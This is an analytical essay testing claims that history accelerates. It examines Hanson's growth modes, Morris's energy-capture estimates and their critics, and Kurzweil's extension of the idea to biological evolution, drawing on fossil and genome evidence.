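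Gerhard Lenski, another sociologist, classified societies mainly by how they get their food. His main stages in *Power and Privilege* (1966) and *Human Societies* (1970) are hunting and gathering, horticulture with hoes or digging sticks, agriculture with plows, and industry. Lenski did believe in acceleration, because he thought a society with more inventions has more ways to combine them into new ones. His reasoning is close to Kurzweil's.

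His extra stage makes the shortening much less regular, though. If plow farming began around 3000 BCE, horticulture lasted about 6,700 years and plow farming about 4,800. Foraging then lasted 45 times as long as horticulture, horticulture only 1.4 times as long as plow farming, and plow farming 31 times as long as industry before computers. The plow was an important invention, so this version is hard to dismiss as an arbitrary subdivision.

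### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, avoids much of the trouble with dates by using growth rates instead. He divides history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady pace, and a new epoch begins only when that pace changes.

In a draft from May 2000, Hanson started with estimates of world product by the economist Brad De Long, who had combined population estimates with a simple rule relating population growth to income per person. For the period before 10,000 BCE, Hanson instead used newer population figures, partly from genetics: about 10,000 people in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE. Those two of the series' 54 data points cover more than 99 percent of the time span. Between them, the population doubled about every 221,000 years.

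Hanson then added several exponential curves together and adjusted their sizes and growth rates to fit the data. A fast-growing curve that starts tiny has almost no effect on the total for a long time, then overtakes the slower ones within a few doublings. A sum of four such curves fit the data with an average error of 1.8 percent, while the best simple hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004, had an error of 10 percent. The four curves fit better partly because they have eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has only two or three.

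One of the four curves, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no clear historical meaning. It seemed to be there only because a plain sum makes the shift from farming to industry too abrupt. Hanson therefore tried a formula economists use to combine inputs, in which total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes. When a = 1, this is a plain sum. When a is large, the total follows the larger mode, so the switch is sharp. When a is close to 0, growth rises slowly from the old rate to the new one. With this formula, three curves fitted slightly better than the four had with a plain sum.

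| Growth mode | Doubling time in the four-curve sum | Doubling time in Hanson's preferred model | Growth of world product during the mode, preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 480-fold |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | about 190-fold |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | more than 580-fold by 2000 |

In the preferred model, the shift to farming is sharp, with *a* at 2.4. This is plausible, since farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labor. For the shift to industry, *a* is only 0.094, and Hanson suggests that industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied farms with better technology.

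Nobody has observed the 6.3-year doubling time for industry. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years. He explained the gap by saying that the transition was still under way and that the industrial contribution would not overtake the older one until 2020. His regularity depends on this interpretation. A 6.3-year doubling time makes industry about 144 times faster than farming, which looks similar to the roughly 246-fold speedup from foraging to farming, but the observed 15 years gives a speedup of only about 60-fold.

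### What Hanson inferred about a next mode

Hanson asked what would happen if another transition resembled the earlier ones. Dividing a doubling time of 6.3 years by the speedups in his preferred model, including the one from animal brain growth to foraging, gave new doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. The four-curve sum gave a wider range, from about 18 days to four years. In one illustration, a new growth mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had since two million BCE.

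His dates for the transition varied widely. If industry produced only as much growth as foraging or farming had, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, before he finished the paper. Another way of counting doublings gave 2067 or 2075, and comparisons with the growth of animal brains gave 2072 or 2120. In the final abstract, he concludes that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days.

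Hanson also fitted both models to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with actual growth in the twentieth century. The four-curve sum predicted 35-fold growth, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it placed industry's takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. Its doubling time for industry was nearly the same as when fitted to the full data, so Hanson considered the growth rates more reliable than the dates.

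The preferred model has fit less well since 2000. When the old and new contributions are equal, its growth rate is the average of the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5 percent a year. The fitted formula therefore implies that world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019. According to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), it only doubled. That makes a coming six-year doubling time for industry doubtful, along with the forecast that depends on it, of a doubling time measured in weeks.

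Even a much smaller increase in the growth rate would matter a great deal. In an interview with Ian Morris for 80,000 Hours, the host Rob Wiblin guessed that industry had raised the growth rate by a factor of three or ten. If growth tripled again, from 3.5 to 10.5 percent a year, the world economy would become about 22,000 times larger in a century. Morris agreed that growth rates have risen over history, but warned that in some centuries societies stagnated or declined.

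Hanson doesn't claim to know what starts a new mode. One possibility is that it needs an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. The new mode could then exist on a small scale long before it affects the economy as a whole. A possible example he gives is scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. Roodman notes that, taken literally, the model has farming and industry already growing among our apelike ancestors two million years ago. That is implausible as history, but the curves can still summarize how growth rates changed.

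### Do the epochs show acceleration?

Three completed epochs are very little evidence, because three different lengths in random order have a one in six chance of running from longest to shortest. Hanson's 54 data points don't add much, because they contain only two transitions between human growth modes. He adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, but concedes that brain size is not directly comparable with economic output. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, he answers that we can't be very sure of patterns on this scale but would be foolish to ignore them. A better answer is that the epochs differ so much in length that no plausible error in the dates could make farming as long as foraging or industry as long as farming. This supports the order of the epochs, but not a formula for the length of the next one.

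The current epoch always looks short because it isn't over. A scholar in 1500 could have announced an age of print, then about fifty years old, and concluded that history was speeding up. If nothing replaces the information age by 2110, it will have lasted longer than the industrial epoch before it. Someone defending acceleration can avoid this problem by comparing growth rates, which can be measured before an epoch ends. The economy grows far faster now than it did under farming, but growth has not sped up again in the information age. Roodman reports that American output per person has grown steadily since 1820, at an average of 1.7 percent a year, and Hanson treats computers so far as part of the industrial mode.

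People also choose the boundaries in hindsight, and a different choice can produce an equally tidy pattern. Roodman describes a law of acceleration that François Meyer proposed in 1947, based on upswings in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between these dates shrink by factors of about 2.4 and 2.5, a far more regular pattern than that of the epochs in the table above. Yet Meyer's list includes neither the beginning of farming nor the computer. Fitting growth rates to data leaves less room for choice, because the data then determine when each mode takes over. Karnofsky considers it undisputed that the period since the Industrial Revolution is much shorter than the two before it and has had much faster growth. He leaves open whether that came from a new growth mode or from continuous acceleration, which other researchers model with a single smooth curve.

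Farming is an especially awkward boundary between epochs because it began slowly and in many places. People domesticated plants in dozens of regions without intending to, according to *Plant domestication and agricultural ecologies* (Fuller, Denham and Allaby, 2023). At el-Hemmeh in southern Jordan, Whitlam and colleagues found barley and emmer wheat that were still wild in form between about 9400 and 8700 BCE. By 7500–7000 BCE, most of the cereals there had ears that held their grain until threshing, a mark of domestication. Wheat and barley took 3,000 to 4,000 years to become fully domesticated, according to *On the Origins and Dissemination of Domesticated Sorghum and Pearl Millet*. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* (Stevens, Zhuang and Fuller, 2024) dates the domestication of millet in northern China to between 8300 and 4300 BCE. Many societies were neither clearly foragers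 nor clearly farmers, as some cultivated wild species or combined farming with foraging (Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues, 2025, *Unravelling domestication*).

The slowness of the transition to farming is consistent with acceleration. A 4,000-year transition would have lasted almost eighteen times as long as industry has existed, so the transitions have shortened along with the epochs. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson argues that the growth rate should have risen smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until it nearly reached the full farming rate 5,000 years ago, much as it rose between 1600 and 1900. He cites evidence that people made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already resembled much later ones. These finds suggest a gradual buildup, but they don't measure growth, and such a slow change is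 hard to reconcile with the sharp transition in his preferred model.

Farming began independently in many regions, so one lucky invention is unlikely to explain the whole change. But this doesn't show that accumulated tools and knowledge caused it, because all these regions also shared the warmer, steadier climate that followed the last ice age. If the earlier climate was too cold and variable for farming to be practical, the length of the foraging epoch depended partly on climate, not just on how slowly people improved their tools.

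A short epoch could simply contain less change than a long one. Hanson has a good reply for industry. Each of his growth modes multiplied world product at least a couple of hundred times, so if industry produced a comparable increase in a few centuries, the economy did change faster. The information age has not yet produced that much growth. At 3.5 percent a year, world product has grown about 11.5-fold since 1955, or three and a half doublings, compared with at least seven and a half in each of Hanson's modes.

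World product is also a poor measure of how much people's lives changed. For most of history, extra output mainly supported more people at close to subsistence. The 480-fold growth under foraging meant many more foragers, most of them no richer than their ancestors. Farming brought permanent villages, new diseases and eventually kings, even though most farmers also remained near subsistence. Energy use per person, which Morris has estimated since the Ice Age, at least doesn't rise merely because there are more people.

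## Ian Morris's estimates of energy use since the Ice Age

Morris made his estimates to settle an argument about Western power, and acceleration was a side issue. Some historians trace the West's dominance to advantages it had thousands of years ago, while others credit lucky breaks around 1800. Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, argued that the two sides were talking past each other because they had never agreed on what to measure. He scored East and West on an index running from 14,000 BCE to 2000 CE. The e-book documents the numbers behind his history *Why the West Rules—For Now*, and readers can also use its figures to calculate how fast energy use per person grew in each period.

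### The index

Morris defines social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment and get things done. He scores it on four traits. Energy capture is all the energy people obtain as food, animal feed, fuel and raw materials, measured in kilocalories per person per day. He measures organization by the population of the largest city. War-making capacity covers the size, weapons and effectiveness of armies, and information technology combines literacy and numeracy with the power of the available media.

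The region that led on a trait in 2000 gets 250 points for it, and all other scores are proportional. Americans captured about 230,000 kilocalories a day in 2000, so one point equals 920 kilocalories a day. Foragers in 14,000 BCE captured 4,000 kilocalories a day, which gives them 4.36 points.

Morris compares only the most developed part of each region, which he calls its core. The Western core starts in the hills of southwest Asia, where farming began, and by 2000 CE it has moved through Egypt, Mesopotamia, Roman Italy and northwest Europe to the United States. The Eastern core stays in the Yellow and Yangzi river valleys for most of history and includes Japan in some later periods. His series therefore follows whichever society was ahead and can hide a collapse. Mesopotamia and Egypt both collapsed after 2200 BCE, but Egypt had recovered by his next measurement, in 2000 BCE, and the Western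 score kept rising.

The four traits have equal weight in 2000 but very unequal weight before that. Currie (2014) pointed out in *Developing Scales of Development*, a review of Morris's later book on the index, that energy generally makes up 75 percent or more of the total. By Morris's figures, it accounts for 78 percent of the Western score in 1 CE, 82 percent in 1800 and 28 percent in 2000. This is because Morris measures every trait against its level in 2000, and weapons and media improved so much in the twentieth century that their earlier scores are close to zero.

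Whether growth sped up in the twentieth century depends on the measure. The Western index rose 3.4-fold in the nineteenth century and 5.3-fold in the twentieth, a clear speedup, but energy capture grew by nearly the same factor in both centuries, 2.4-fold and then 2.5-fold. The largest city in either core grew about sixfold in the nineteenth century and only fourfold in the twentieth. Currie considers city size probably the most objective of the index's four measures.

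The speedup in the index comes from war-making capacity, which rose 50-fold in the twentieth century, and information technology, which rose 78-fold. Both numbers depend heavily on Morris's judgment. For information technology, he multiplies a literacy score by a factor for the media in use, which is 2.5 for the United States in 2000 and 0.01 for Japan in 1900. Modern media are far more powerful than those of 1900, but nothing in the historical record fixes the ratio at 250 rather than 25 or 2,500. Morris includes these traits because he thinks energy alone gives a distorted picture of the period since the Industrial Revolution, when small gains in energy have allowed much larger gains in what people do with it.

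### How Morris estimates energy capture

Morris started from a diagram that the geoscientist Earl Cook published in *Scientific American* in 1971. It showed energy use per person at six stages, from early human ancestors to modern North America, but cited no sources. Morris used Cook's figures as rough orders of magnitude and adjusted them using the evidence available for each period, working backward from the best-documented dates.

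Good statistics exist for 2000. For 1800 and 1900, Morris combined data on fossil fuels with estimates of the wood, straw and other plant and animal material that people used. His total for 1800 is 38,000 kilocalories, of which 7,000 came from fossil fuels, 6,000 from food and animal feed, and 25,000 from other plant and animal material. His total for 1900 is 92,000, with 41,000 from fossil fuels and 43,000 from other plant and animal material. He calls this a 242 percent increase, but by his own figures it is 142 percent. Fossil fuels account for about five-eighths of the century's growth.

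Rome's energy use is much harder to estimate. Converting wages into the wheat they could buy gives anything from 12,000 to 43,000 kilocalories a day for workers in Rome and Pompeii. Estimates of output per person give at most about 14,000 per working day for the empire as a whole. Morris thinks the output estimates are too low because they add at most 75 percent to basic food needs for everything else. He cites archaeological evidence of large houses with good plumbing, a peak in shipwrecks and lead pollution, and a single dump in Rome with the remains of 25 million pots used to ship olive oil. Cook had allowed well over 300 percent on top of food for an ordinary advanced farming society. Morris suspects that the figure for Roman Italy was closer to 400 percent, and so estimates 31,000 kilocalories a day.

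The best evidence for energy use in China under the Song dynasty (960–1279) comes from metal production. The historian Robert Hartwell calculated from tax records that China produced 75,000 to 150,000 tons of iron in 1078, about twelve times as much as in 850. One later specialist thought his figures were off by a factor of ten, while another found faults in his reading of the texts but accepted the numbers. By the 1070s the capital, Kaifeng, had markets that sold only coal. Morris infers that energy use was near the Roman level and well below that of Britain in 1800, and he estimates 30,000 kilocalories for 1100. He considers anything below 25,000 or above 35,000 very unlikely.

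Morris is more confident in his estimate for foragers at the end of the Ice Age than in his estimates for anyone else before the eighteenth century. People need about 2,000 kilocalories of food a day to survive, and he adds another 2,000 for fuel, clothing, tools and shelter. He argues that much lower or higher energy use would have left poorer or richer remains than archaeologists find.

For the period between these foragers and the ancient Greeks, Morris relies mostly on comparing settlements. At Abu Hureyra in Syria, excavators found the postholes of flimsy huts from about 12,000 BCE beneath a mudbrick house from about 8000 BCE. By 4500 BCE, a house at Tell Madhhur in Iraq covered 170 square meters. Such finds make it clear that energy capture rose, but not by how much. Morris suggests that it doubled between 9600 and 3500 BCE, from 5,500 to 11,000 kilocalories.

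### Growth rates since 14,000 BCE

The table gives Morris's Western estimates at the main turning points, in kilocalories per person per day, and the average growth rates they imply.

| Period | Start | End | Average growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000–10,000 BCE | 4,000 | 5,000 | 0.006% | 12,400 years |
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 5,000 | 8,000 | 0.009% | 7,400 years |
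| 5000–3000 BCE | 8,000 | 12,000 | 0.020% | 3,400 years |
| 3000–1300 BCE | 12,000 | 21,500 | 0.034% | 2,000 years |
| 1300–1000 BCE | 21,500 | 20,000 | −0.024% | – |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 20,000 | 31,000 | 0.044% | 1,600 years |
| 1–100 CE | 31,000 | 31,000 | 0 | – |
| 100–700 CE | 31,000 | 25,000 | −0.036% | – |
| 700–1500 | 25,000 | 27,000 | 0.010% | 7,200 years |
| 1500–1700 | 27,000 | 32,000 | 0.085% | 820 years |
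| 1700–1800 | 32,000 | 38,000 | 0.17% | 400 years |
| 1800–1900 | 38,000 | 92,000 | 0.89% | 78 years |
| 1900–2000 | 92,000 | 230,000 | 0.92% | 76 years |

Growth was extremely slow for most of this time, but it sped up in each period until the Roman peak, except the one after 1300 BCE, when Bronze Age states collapsed. Energy capture then rose by only 3 percent between 1 CE and 1700, a slower rate than at the end of the Ice Age. Morris believes that farming empires had reached a limit slightly above 30,000 kilocalories, which Song China also hit and could not exceed.

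Growth resumed after 1500 and then became about five times faster around 1800, by far the sharpest break in the table. It did not speed up noticeably after that. Growth was slightly faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, at 0.92 percent a year against 0.89, but the order would be reversed if the estimate for 1900 were 2 percent higher. The change in which countries make up the Western core also raises the twentieth-century figure. In 1900 the core included Germany, France and Britain as well as the United States, but in 2000 it was the United States alone, where people use much more energy than Europeans do.

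Growth in the East's energy use did speed up in the twentieth century, from 0.31 to 0.76 percent a year. But the East was adopting fossil-fuel technology that the West already had, so this is weak evidence that the leading societies were advancing faster.

Morris (2022), in *Prosperity in the Very Long Run*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, describes the pattern as exponential growth "with the exponent increasing over time," interrupted by periods of stagnation and decline. This is fair for the period up to Rome and the years from 1500 to 1900, but it leaves out how long the main interruption lasted. Morris also writes that energy capture doubled every 2,500 years between 10,000 BCE and 1800 CE, and every 75 years or so since. His own figures give a doubling time of about 4,000 years for the earlier period, which makes the contrast greater.

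### How far the estimates could be wrong

Morris says the margin of error in his index is probably less than 10 percent and definitely less than 20. He set these limits by raising all the Western scores and lowering all the Eastern ones, or the reverse, and judging whether the results were still believable, so they are not statistical margins. With a 20 percent shift, for example, imperial Rome scores only 5 points below industrial Japan in 1900, which he says cannot be true. *Why America Won't Be Great Again* (2020), a post on the blog Economics from the Top Down, uses the data and finds them fascinating, but describes them as closer to a back-of-the-envelope guess than a measurement.

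An error that raises or lowers every estimate by the same proportion doesn't affect growth rates, but an estimate that is too high for one date and too low for the next does. If each figure could be off by 10 percent in either direction, growth was between −0.03 and 0.37 percent a year in the eighteenth century and between 0.69 and 1.09 percent in the nineteenth. These ranges don't overlap, so errors of that size can't explain the break around 1800.

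The acceleration before Rome is much less certain. Cook had estimated that early farmers used 12,000 kilocalories in 5000 BCE, while Morris estimates 8,000. If Cook's figure replaces Morris's, and Morris's estimates for 10,000 and 1300 BCE stay the same, growth was about 0.018 percent a year before 5000 BCE and 0.016 percent after it, so there was no acceleration. Morris has a good reason to prefer a lower number, since archaeologists now know that farming took thousands of years to develop. But he also rejects Cook's figure because it would make growth slow down after 5000 BCE, which he finds hard to reconcile with the archaeological remains. To that extent he used acceleration to choose the number, so the number isn't independent evidence for acceleration.

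Estimates for Rome differ even more. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil wrote in 2010 that Americans use thirty to fifty times as much energy as Romans did. Morris calculates that this would put Rome between 4,600 and 7,700 kilocalories, at most a quarter of Morris's own estimate. If Smil and Morris's figure for 1700 are both right, energy use per person at least quadrupled between Roman times and 1700, and there was no long stagnation.

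Morris replies that Smil's estimate would group Rome with some of the simplest farming societies on record. It also implies that Romans used about an eighth as much non-food energy as northwest Europeans did in the eighteenth century, according to data in one of Smil's earlier books. Morris's figure seems closer to the truth, given Roman houses, baths and metalwork. But the two experts' estimates differ by a factor of four or more, which is hard to reconcile with a 20 percent margin of error.

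### Energy use since the 1970s

Morris gives only one figure per century, so his estimates don't show how growth changed within the twentieth. Cook had estimated that North Americans around 1970 used 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, the same figure Morris gives for the United States in 2000. If both are right, energy use per person in the leading country didn't grow between about 1970 and 2000. The century's whole increase would then have come before about 1970, at 1.3 percent a year, which was faster than in the nineteenth century. Cook's estimate is rough, but even if it was 10 percent too high, growth after 1970 would have been only about 0.35 percent a year.

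A plateau like this is direct evidence against the claim that people capture energy at an ever faster rate. It is weaker evidence about technology in general, because people can get more out of the same amount of energy. A well-insulated house, for example, needs less fuel to stay just as warm. Morris acknowledges that his scores ignore efficiency. He thinks including it would strengthen the upward pattern, but he found no straightforward way to measure it across history.

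This defense is reasonable, but if energy use stopped tracking progress around 1970, the long energy series can't show that progress has sped up since then. Someone who believes it has must use another measure, such as computing power, which doesn't reach back to Rome or the Ice Age. They then have to substitute the steep part of the computing series for the flat part of the energy series.

### Were people better off before 1800?

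The economic historian Gregory Clark denies that living standards rose over the long run before industry. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), he wrote that the average person in 1800 was no better off than the average person of 100,000 BC. He follows Thomas Malthus in reasoning that when people produced more food, they had more children, until food per person fell back to where it started. On this view, living standards fluctuated around a flat line through prehistory and most of history, then rose steeply.

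Morris answers that Malthus was writing about food, which Malthus himself distinguished from manufactured goods. Extra children eat the extra grain, but they don't use up a better roof or an iron plow. Morris estimates that people in 1500 CE were roughly three times as prosperous in such goods as people in 4000 BCE, though he accepts that their diets and health were typically no better.

Clark and Morris therefore disagree less than they seem to. Clark is largely right about food and health, and Morris is right that houses and possessions improved. Morris's own estimates of consumption in money also rise less than his energy figures. He puts a typical forager's consumption at about $1.10 a day in 1990 prices, an ancient peasant's at about $2, and an Athenian's in the classical period, when Athens was one of the richest ancient societies, at $3 to $4. Greeks of that period captured five or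 six times as much energy as foragers, so much of the extra energy did not become extra income.

Clark also reviewed Morris's book on the index, *The Measure of Civilization*, in 2014. He welcomed the attempt at quantification but objected to how Morris classified energy. According to Morris, Clark argued that foragers in 10,000 BCE lived mostly on meat from wild animals, which had eaten huge amounts of plants.

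Counting what wild game ate could remove most of the early growth in Morris's estimates. He estimates that a calorie of meat takes about ten calories of feed, and he counts that feed when people supply it to livestock. If one counts the food of wild game in the same way, and assumes that foragers got half of their 2,000 kilocalories of food from meat, their food alone would represent 11,000 kilocalories and their total energy capture would be 13,000. Morris's Western core reached that level only after 3000 BCE. Morris replies that plant remains and bone chemistry show that even Neanderthals in Ice Age Europe ate a remarkable range of plants. That weakens Clark's claim about diet, but even a modest share of meat would raise the starting figure considerably.

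If energy capture is supposed to measure people's control over their surroundings, Morris is right to leave out grass that grew and deer that grazed without human help. If it is supposed to measure all the energy behind what people consumed, Clark's accounting is better, and the rise from foraging to farming was much smaller than the rise in the table.

Peter Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study history, raised another challenge in *Which Preindustrial Society was the Most Energy-Rich?* (2020). He recalls asking Morris that question and feeling that his own answer had not persuaded Morris. In Morris's tables, the highest figures before heavy use of coal are about 31,000 kilocalories for Rome and slightly more for western Europe and China around 1700. But Morris estimated only the two cores. Since his definition includes animal feed, a herding people with several horses or cattle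 per person might exceed Rome, at least if pasture counts as feed. The ceiling would then apply to farming empires, not all preindustrial societies, and some of the stagnation after Rome would reflect which societies Morris chose to follow.

### The projection to 2100

In *Social Development*, Morris wrote that both East and West would probably reach at least 5,000 points by 2100, compared with 906 for the West and 565 for the East in 2000. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that this simply assumes recent trends continue. The same trends have the East catching up with the West in 2103, though he added, "Take that for what it's worth." If they did continue, the next century would bring four times as much change as the period since the Ice Age.

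That comparison counts added points, and the projection is less dramatic in percentage terms. Going from 906 to 5,000 points takes about 1.7 percent growth a year, the same rate as in the twentieth century, so Morris's forecast assumes no further acceleration. The Western score has doubled between seven and eight times since 14,000 BCE and would double about two and a half times more under this projection.

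The projection also depends on which trend one extends. If the Western index gains as many points in the twenty-first century as it did in the twentieth, it reaches about 1,640. If it grows by the same percentage, it reaches about 4,800, close to Morris's figure. If each of the four traits separately repeats its twentieth-century growth, the total is about 33,000, nearly all of it from war-making and information technology. Energy capture would contribute only about 620 of those points, which would require Americans to use 575,000 kilocalories per person a day, but their energy use appears to have leveled off around 1970.

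In the 2023 interview, Morris repeated that the growth rate itself has been rising. He also went further than his projection, saying he expects our assumptions about the world to be overturned as abruptly as they were by farming and industry. As an illustration, he imagined telling an Ice Age forager that the economy would become 30 times larger. The forager could understand the number but not what it would involve, because no foraging society could ever be that large.

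Morris considered three futures: extinction, a transformation of humanity into something very different, and a world much like today's with better gadgets. He thought the last was unlikely enough to ignore. He argued that business as usual can't continue because resources are limited and people are already damaging the climate and the oceans. He regarded nuclear war as the greatest danger. If people avoid sudden extinction, he thought, a transformation is the only remotely plausible outcome, and he said that the boundaries of humanity as we know it would probably end within a century.

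His argument about resources shows that energy use can't keep growing in the old way, but growth can also slow down rather than explode or collapse. Morris estimates that Western energy capture stayed between 25,000 and 32,000 kilocalories per person per day for the seventeen centuries after 1 CE. It never dropped by more than about a fifth or rose far above its Roman level, even as empires fell and the core moved from Italy to Egypt and then to northwest Europe. A long period of slow or uneven growth is therefore one of the most common outcomes in his data.

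## Kurzweil's extension of the law to biological evolution

Kurzweil's account starts with the Big Bang, far earlier than Morris's estimates, which begin with the foragers of 14,000 BCE. Kurzweil thinks technology continues a process that started with atoms and was already speeding up in living things long before anyone made a tool. If he is right, the charts of computing power cover only the latest part of a trend billions of years old.

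### From atoms to technology

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil divides the past and future into six epochs. They differ in where information is stored, unlike the economic epochs of foraging, farming and industry. In the first epoch, physics and chemistry, information is stored in the structure of atoms and molecules. In the next three, it is stored in DNA (biology), neurons (brains), and hardware and software designs (technology). He places the start of the Singularity in the fifth epoch, when people merge with their technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and fills the universe.

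Kurzweil calls the link between epochs "indirection," meaning that the products of one epoch make the next one possible. DNA recorded the variations that had worked, so later variations could build on them. Animals with DNA evolved brains, and a species with a large brain and an opposable thumb began to make technology.

Kurzweil also gave rough timings in his 2001 essay. He wrote that the first steps, such as primitive cells, took billions of years. During the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main types of animals first appear as fossils, major changes took tens of millions of years. Humanoids then took millions of years to develop, *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and the first technologies tens of thousands. *Kurzweil's Law* (2004) describes early technology as "barely faster than the biological evolution that created our species," so technological change seems to follow smoothly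 from biological evolution.

The start of this sequence is doubtful. According to *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (Sharov, 2006), Earth became habitable about 4 billion years ago, and microbes much like modern bacteria existed by 3.5 billion years ago. If primitive cells evolved on Earth, they therefore took at most about half a billion years to appear. The larger cells with mitochondria, from which plants and animals descend, took at least another 1.2 billion years, so the second step was slower than the first.

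### What could make evolution speed up

Natural selection works on inherited variation, so anything that produces more useful variation or preserves it better could speed up later evolution. Kurzweil's main example is DNA. But bacteria have had DNA for at least 3.5 billion years and have remained bacteria, so something else must explain why other lineages changed so much more.

Sex may have sped up evolution. Suppose two useful mutations arise in different members of a species. If the species reproduces by cloning, no descendant can have both until one of the mutations happens again in a carrier of the other. If the two carriers' descendants mate, a single offspring can inherit both. Mating also breaks up combinations that work well, so it doesn't always speed up adaptation. Bacteria can pass genes directly to unrelated bacteria, which helps antibiotic resistance spread quickly. More complex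 organisms have mostly lost that ability.

Sharov, a geneticist, suggests several ways that genes help other genes become established. A gene that makes DNA copying more accurate protects every other gene, including ones that appear later. A larger genome also has more genes to duplicate, and a spare copy can take on a new function while the original keeps its old one. These feedbacks make the genome grow roughly in proportion to its size, which produces exponential growth at a constant rate, as in the simplest of Kurzweil's equations.

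Kurzweil thinks the body plans of the Cambrian explosion also sped up evolution, because organs such as the brain could then evolve quickly within an existing design. That is plausible for brains, but animals have kept nearly the same basic body plans for about 500 million years, so evolution slowed enormously if it is measured by new body plans.

Brains and culture are better examples. An animal that learns can change its behavior within its lifetime instead of waiting for its species to evolve, although what it learns is lost when it dies unless others have copied it. People copy each other, and speech and writing let them learn from strangers and the dead. A useful idea can spread in a few years, much faster than a useful gene, which takes many generations.

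Other changes slow evolution down. Elephants take decades to produce a new generation, while bacteria can do it in an hour. Large animals also live in smaller populations, where chance has more influence on which genes survive. The biologists Michael Lynch and John Conery proposed that complex genomes arose passively as populations shrank, not because complexity was useful. Sharov disagrees with that interpretation, but one of his reviewers, the biologist Eugene Koonin, thought it explained a good deal. It is therefore hard to say from the mechanisms alone whether evolution should have sped up.

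### Counting genera in the fossil record

Some researchers have tried to measure the acceleration directly. In *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History*, Korotayev, Markov and Grinin recall meeting at a 2005 conference near Moscow, where a chart of China's population from 700 BCE to 1851 looked strikingly similar to a chart of the number of marine genera over the past 542 million years.

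Markov and Korotayev (2007), in *Phanerozoic marine biodiversity follows a hyperbolic trend*, found that a hyperbola fits the number of marine genera over time much better than an exponential does. The hyperbola accounts for 85 percent of the variation, and the exponential for 46 percent. For marine and land genera together, the figures are 95 and 67 percent.

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the number of genera. Korotayev and colleagues suggest that more genera make communities more complex and stable, so each genus survives longer. New species may also create places for others to live, as trees do for insects.

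The main problem is that paleontologists know recent fossils better than old ones. Alroy, Aberhan and colleagues (2008) assembled records representing 3.5 million specimens for *Phanerozoic trends in the global diversity of marine invertebrates*. With the older methods, they found the same steep rise in diversity as earlier researchers. When they corrected for uneven sampling, the rise was modest, with no clear trend after the middle of the Cretaceous, roughly 100 million years ago. Diversity in the Neogene, which began about 23 million years ago, was less than twice its level in the middle of the Paleozoic, some 400 million years ago.

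The correction seriously weakens the case for a hyperbola. Exponential and hyperbolic curves are hard to tell apart over a single doubling, and the corrected data cover less than one. A hyperbola should also rise fastest at the end, where the corrected data are nearly flat.

Even if the number of genera did grow hyperbolically, that would be limited evidence for Kurzweil's law. Korotayev and colleagues note that the rates at which genera appear and die out seem to fluctuate without a clear trend. The number of genera also measures variety, and a sea with twice as many kinds of clams isn't obviously more advanced.

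### Genomes and the age of life

Genomes seem closer to what Kurzweil means by accumulated information. Their total length is a poor guide to complexity, because some single-celled organisms have far more DNA than people do. Sharov therefore estimated the amount of functional, non-repeated DNA in five groups: about 500,000 base pairs for the earliest bacteria-like cells, 2.9 million for the first cells with nuclei, 73 million for worms, 130 million for fish and 480 million for mammals. On a logarithmic scale, these estimates lie close to a straight line that rises 7.8-fold per billion years.

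Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, extended the line back to a single base pair. The line reached that point 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion, long before Earth existed. They concluded that life began elsewhere and arrived on Earth as something like bacterial spores.

The date got most of the attention, but the straightness of the line matters more for Kurzweil's argument. Even if Sharov and Gordon are right, functional genomes grew at a constant percentage rate from the first bacteria to mammals, not an accelerating one.

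Assuming that life began on Earth doesn't help the case for acceleration, because genomes would then have grown from almost nothing to hundreds of thousands of base pairs within a few hundred million years, more than ten times as fast as they have grown since. *Fundamental Complexity Measures of Life* (2012) makes a similar comparison with different figures: a 4,000-fold increase in the 100 million years before the first bacteria, and a 150-fold increase in the 4 billion years from bacteria to humans. The starting value is a guess, but growth slowed dramatically on either set of figures.

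Sharov and Gordon estimate that the largest bacterial genomes doubled about every 756 million years. At that rate, growing from one base pair to 500,000 would take about 14 billion years, longer than the age of the universe. If growth accelerated, it would have been slower early on, and life would have to be even older.

The line may be wrong. Koonin objected that only one of its five points represents cells without nuclei, which were the only life on Earth for 1.5 to 2 billion years, and that there is no evidence their largest genomes grew during that time. He thought complexity had increased in bursts, with a long standstill between the first cells and the complex ones. Chris Adami, whose definition of complexity Sharov had used, called the paper "an example of how not to analyze data." He compared it to using his own four marathon times, which fell on a declining line, to predict when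 he would break the world record.

Marzban, Viswanathan and Yurtsever (2014), in *Earth before life*, also found a statistical problem. Errors in the dates make the fitted line too flat, which makes life look too old. With a typical error of 500 million years, the range of plausible dates for the origin of life just reaches 4.5 billion years ago, the age of Earth, so their correction makes an origin on Earth possible but not the best fit. The philosopher Pigliucci (2013) placed Sharov and Gordon's paper in the borderlands between science and pseudoscience.

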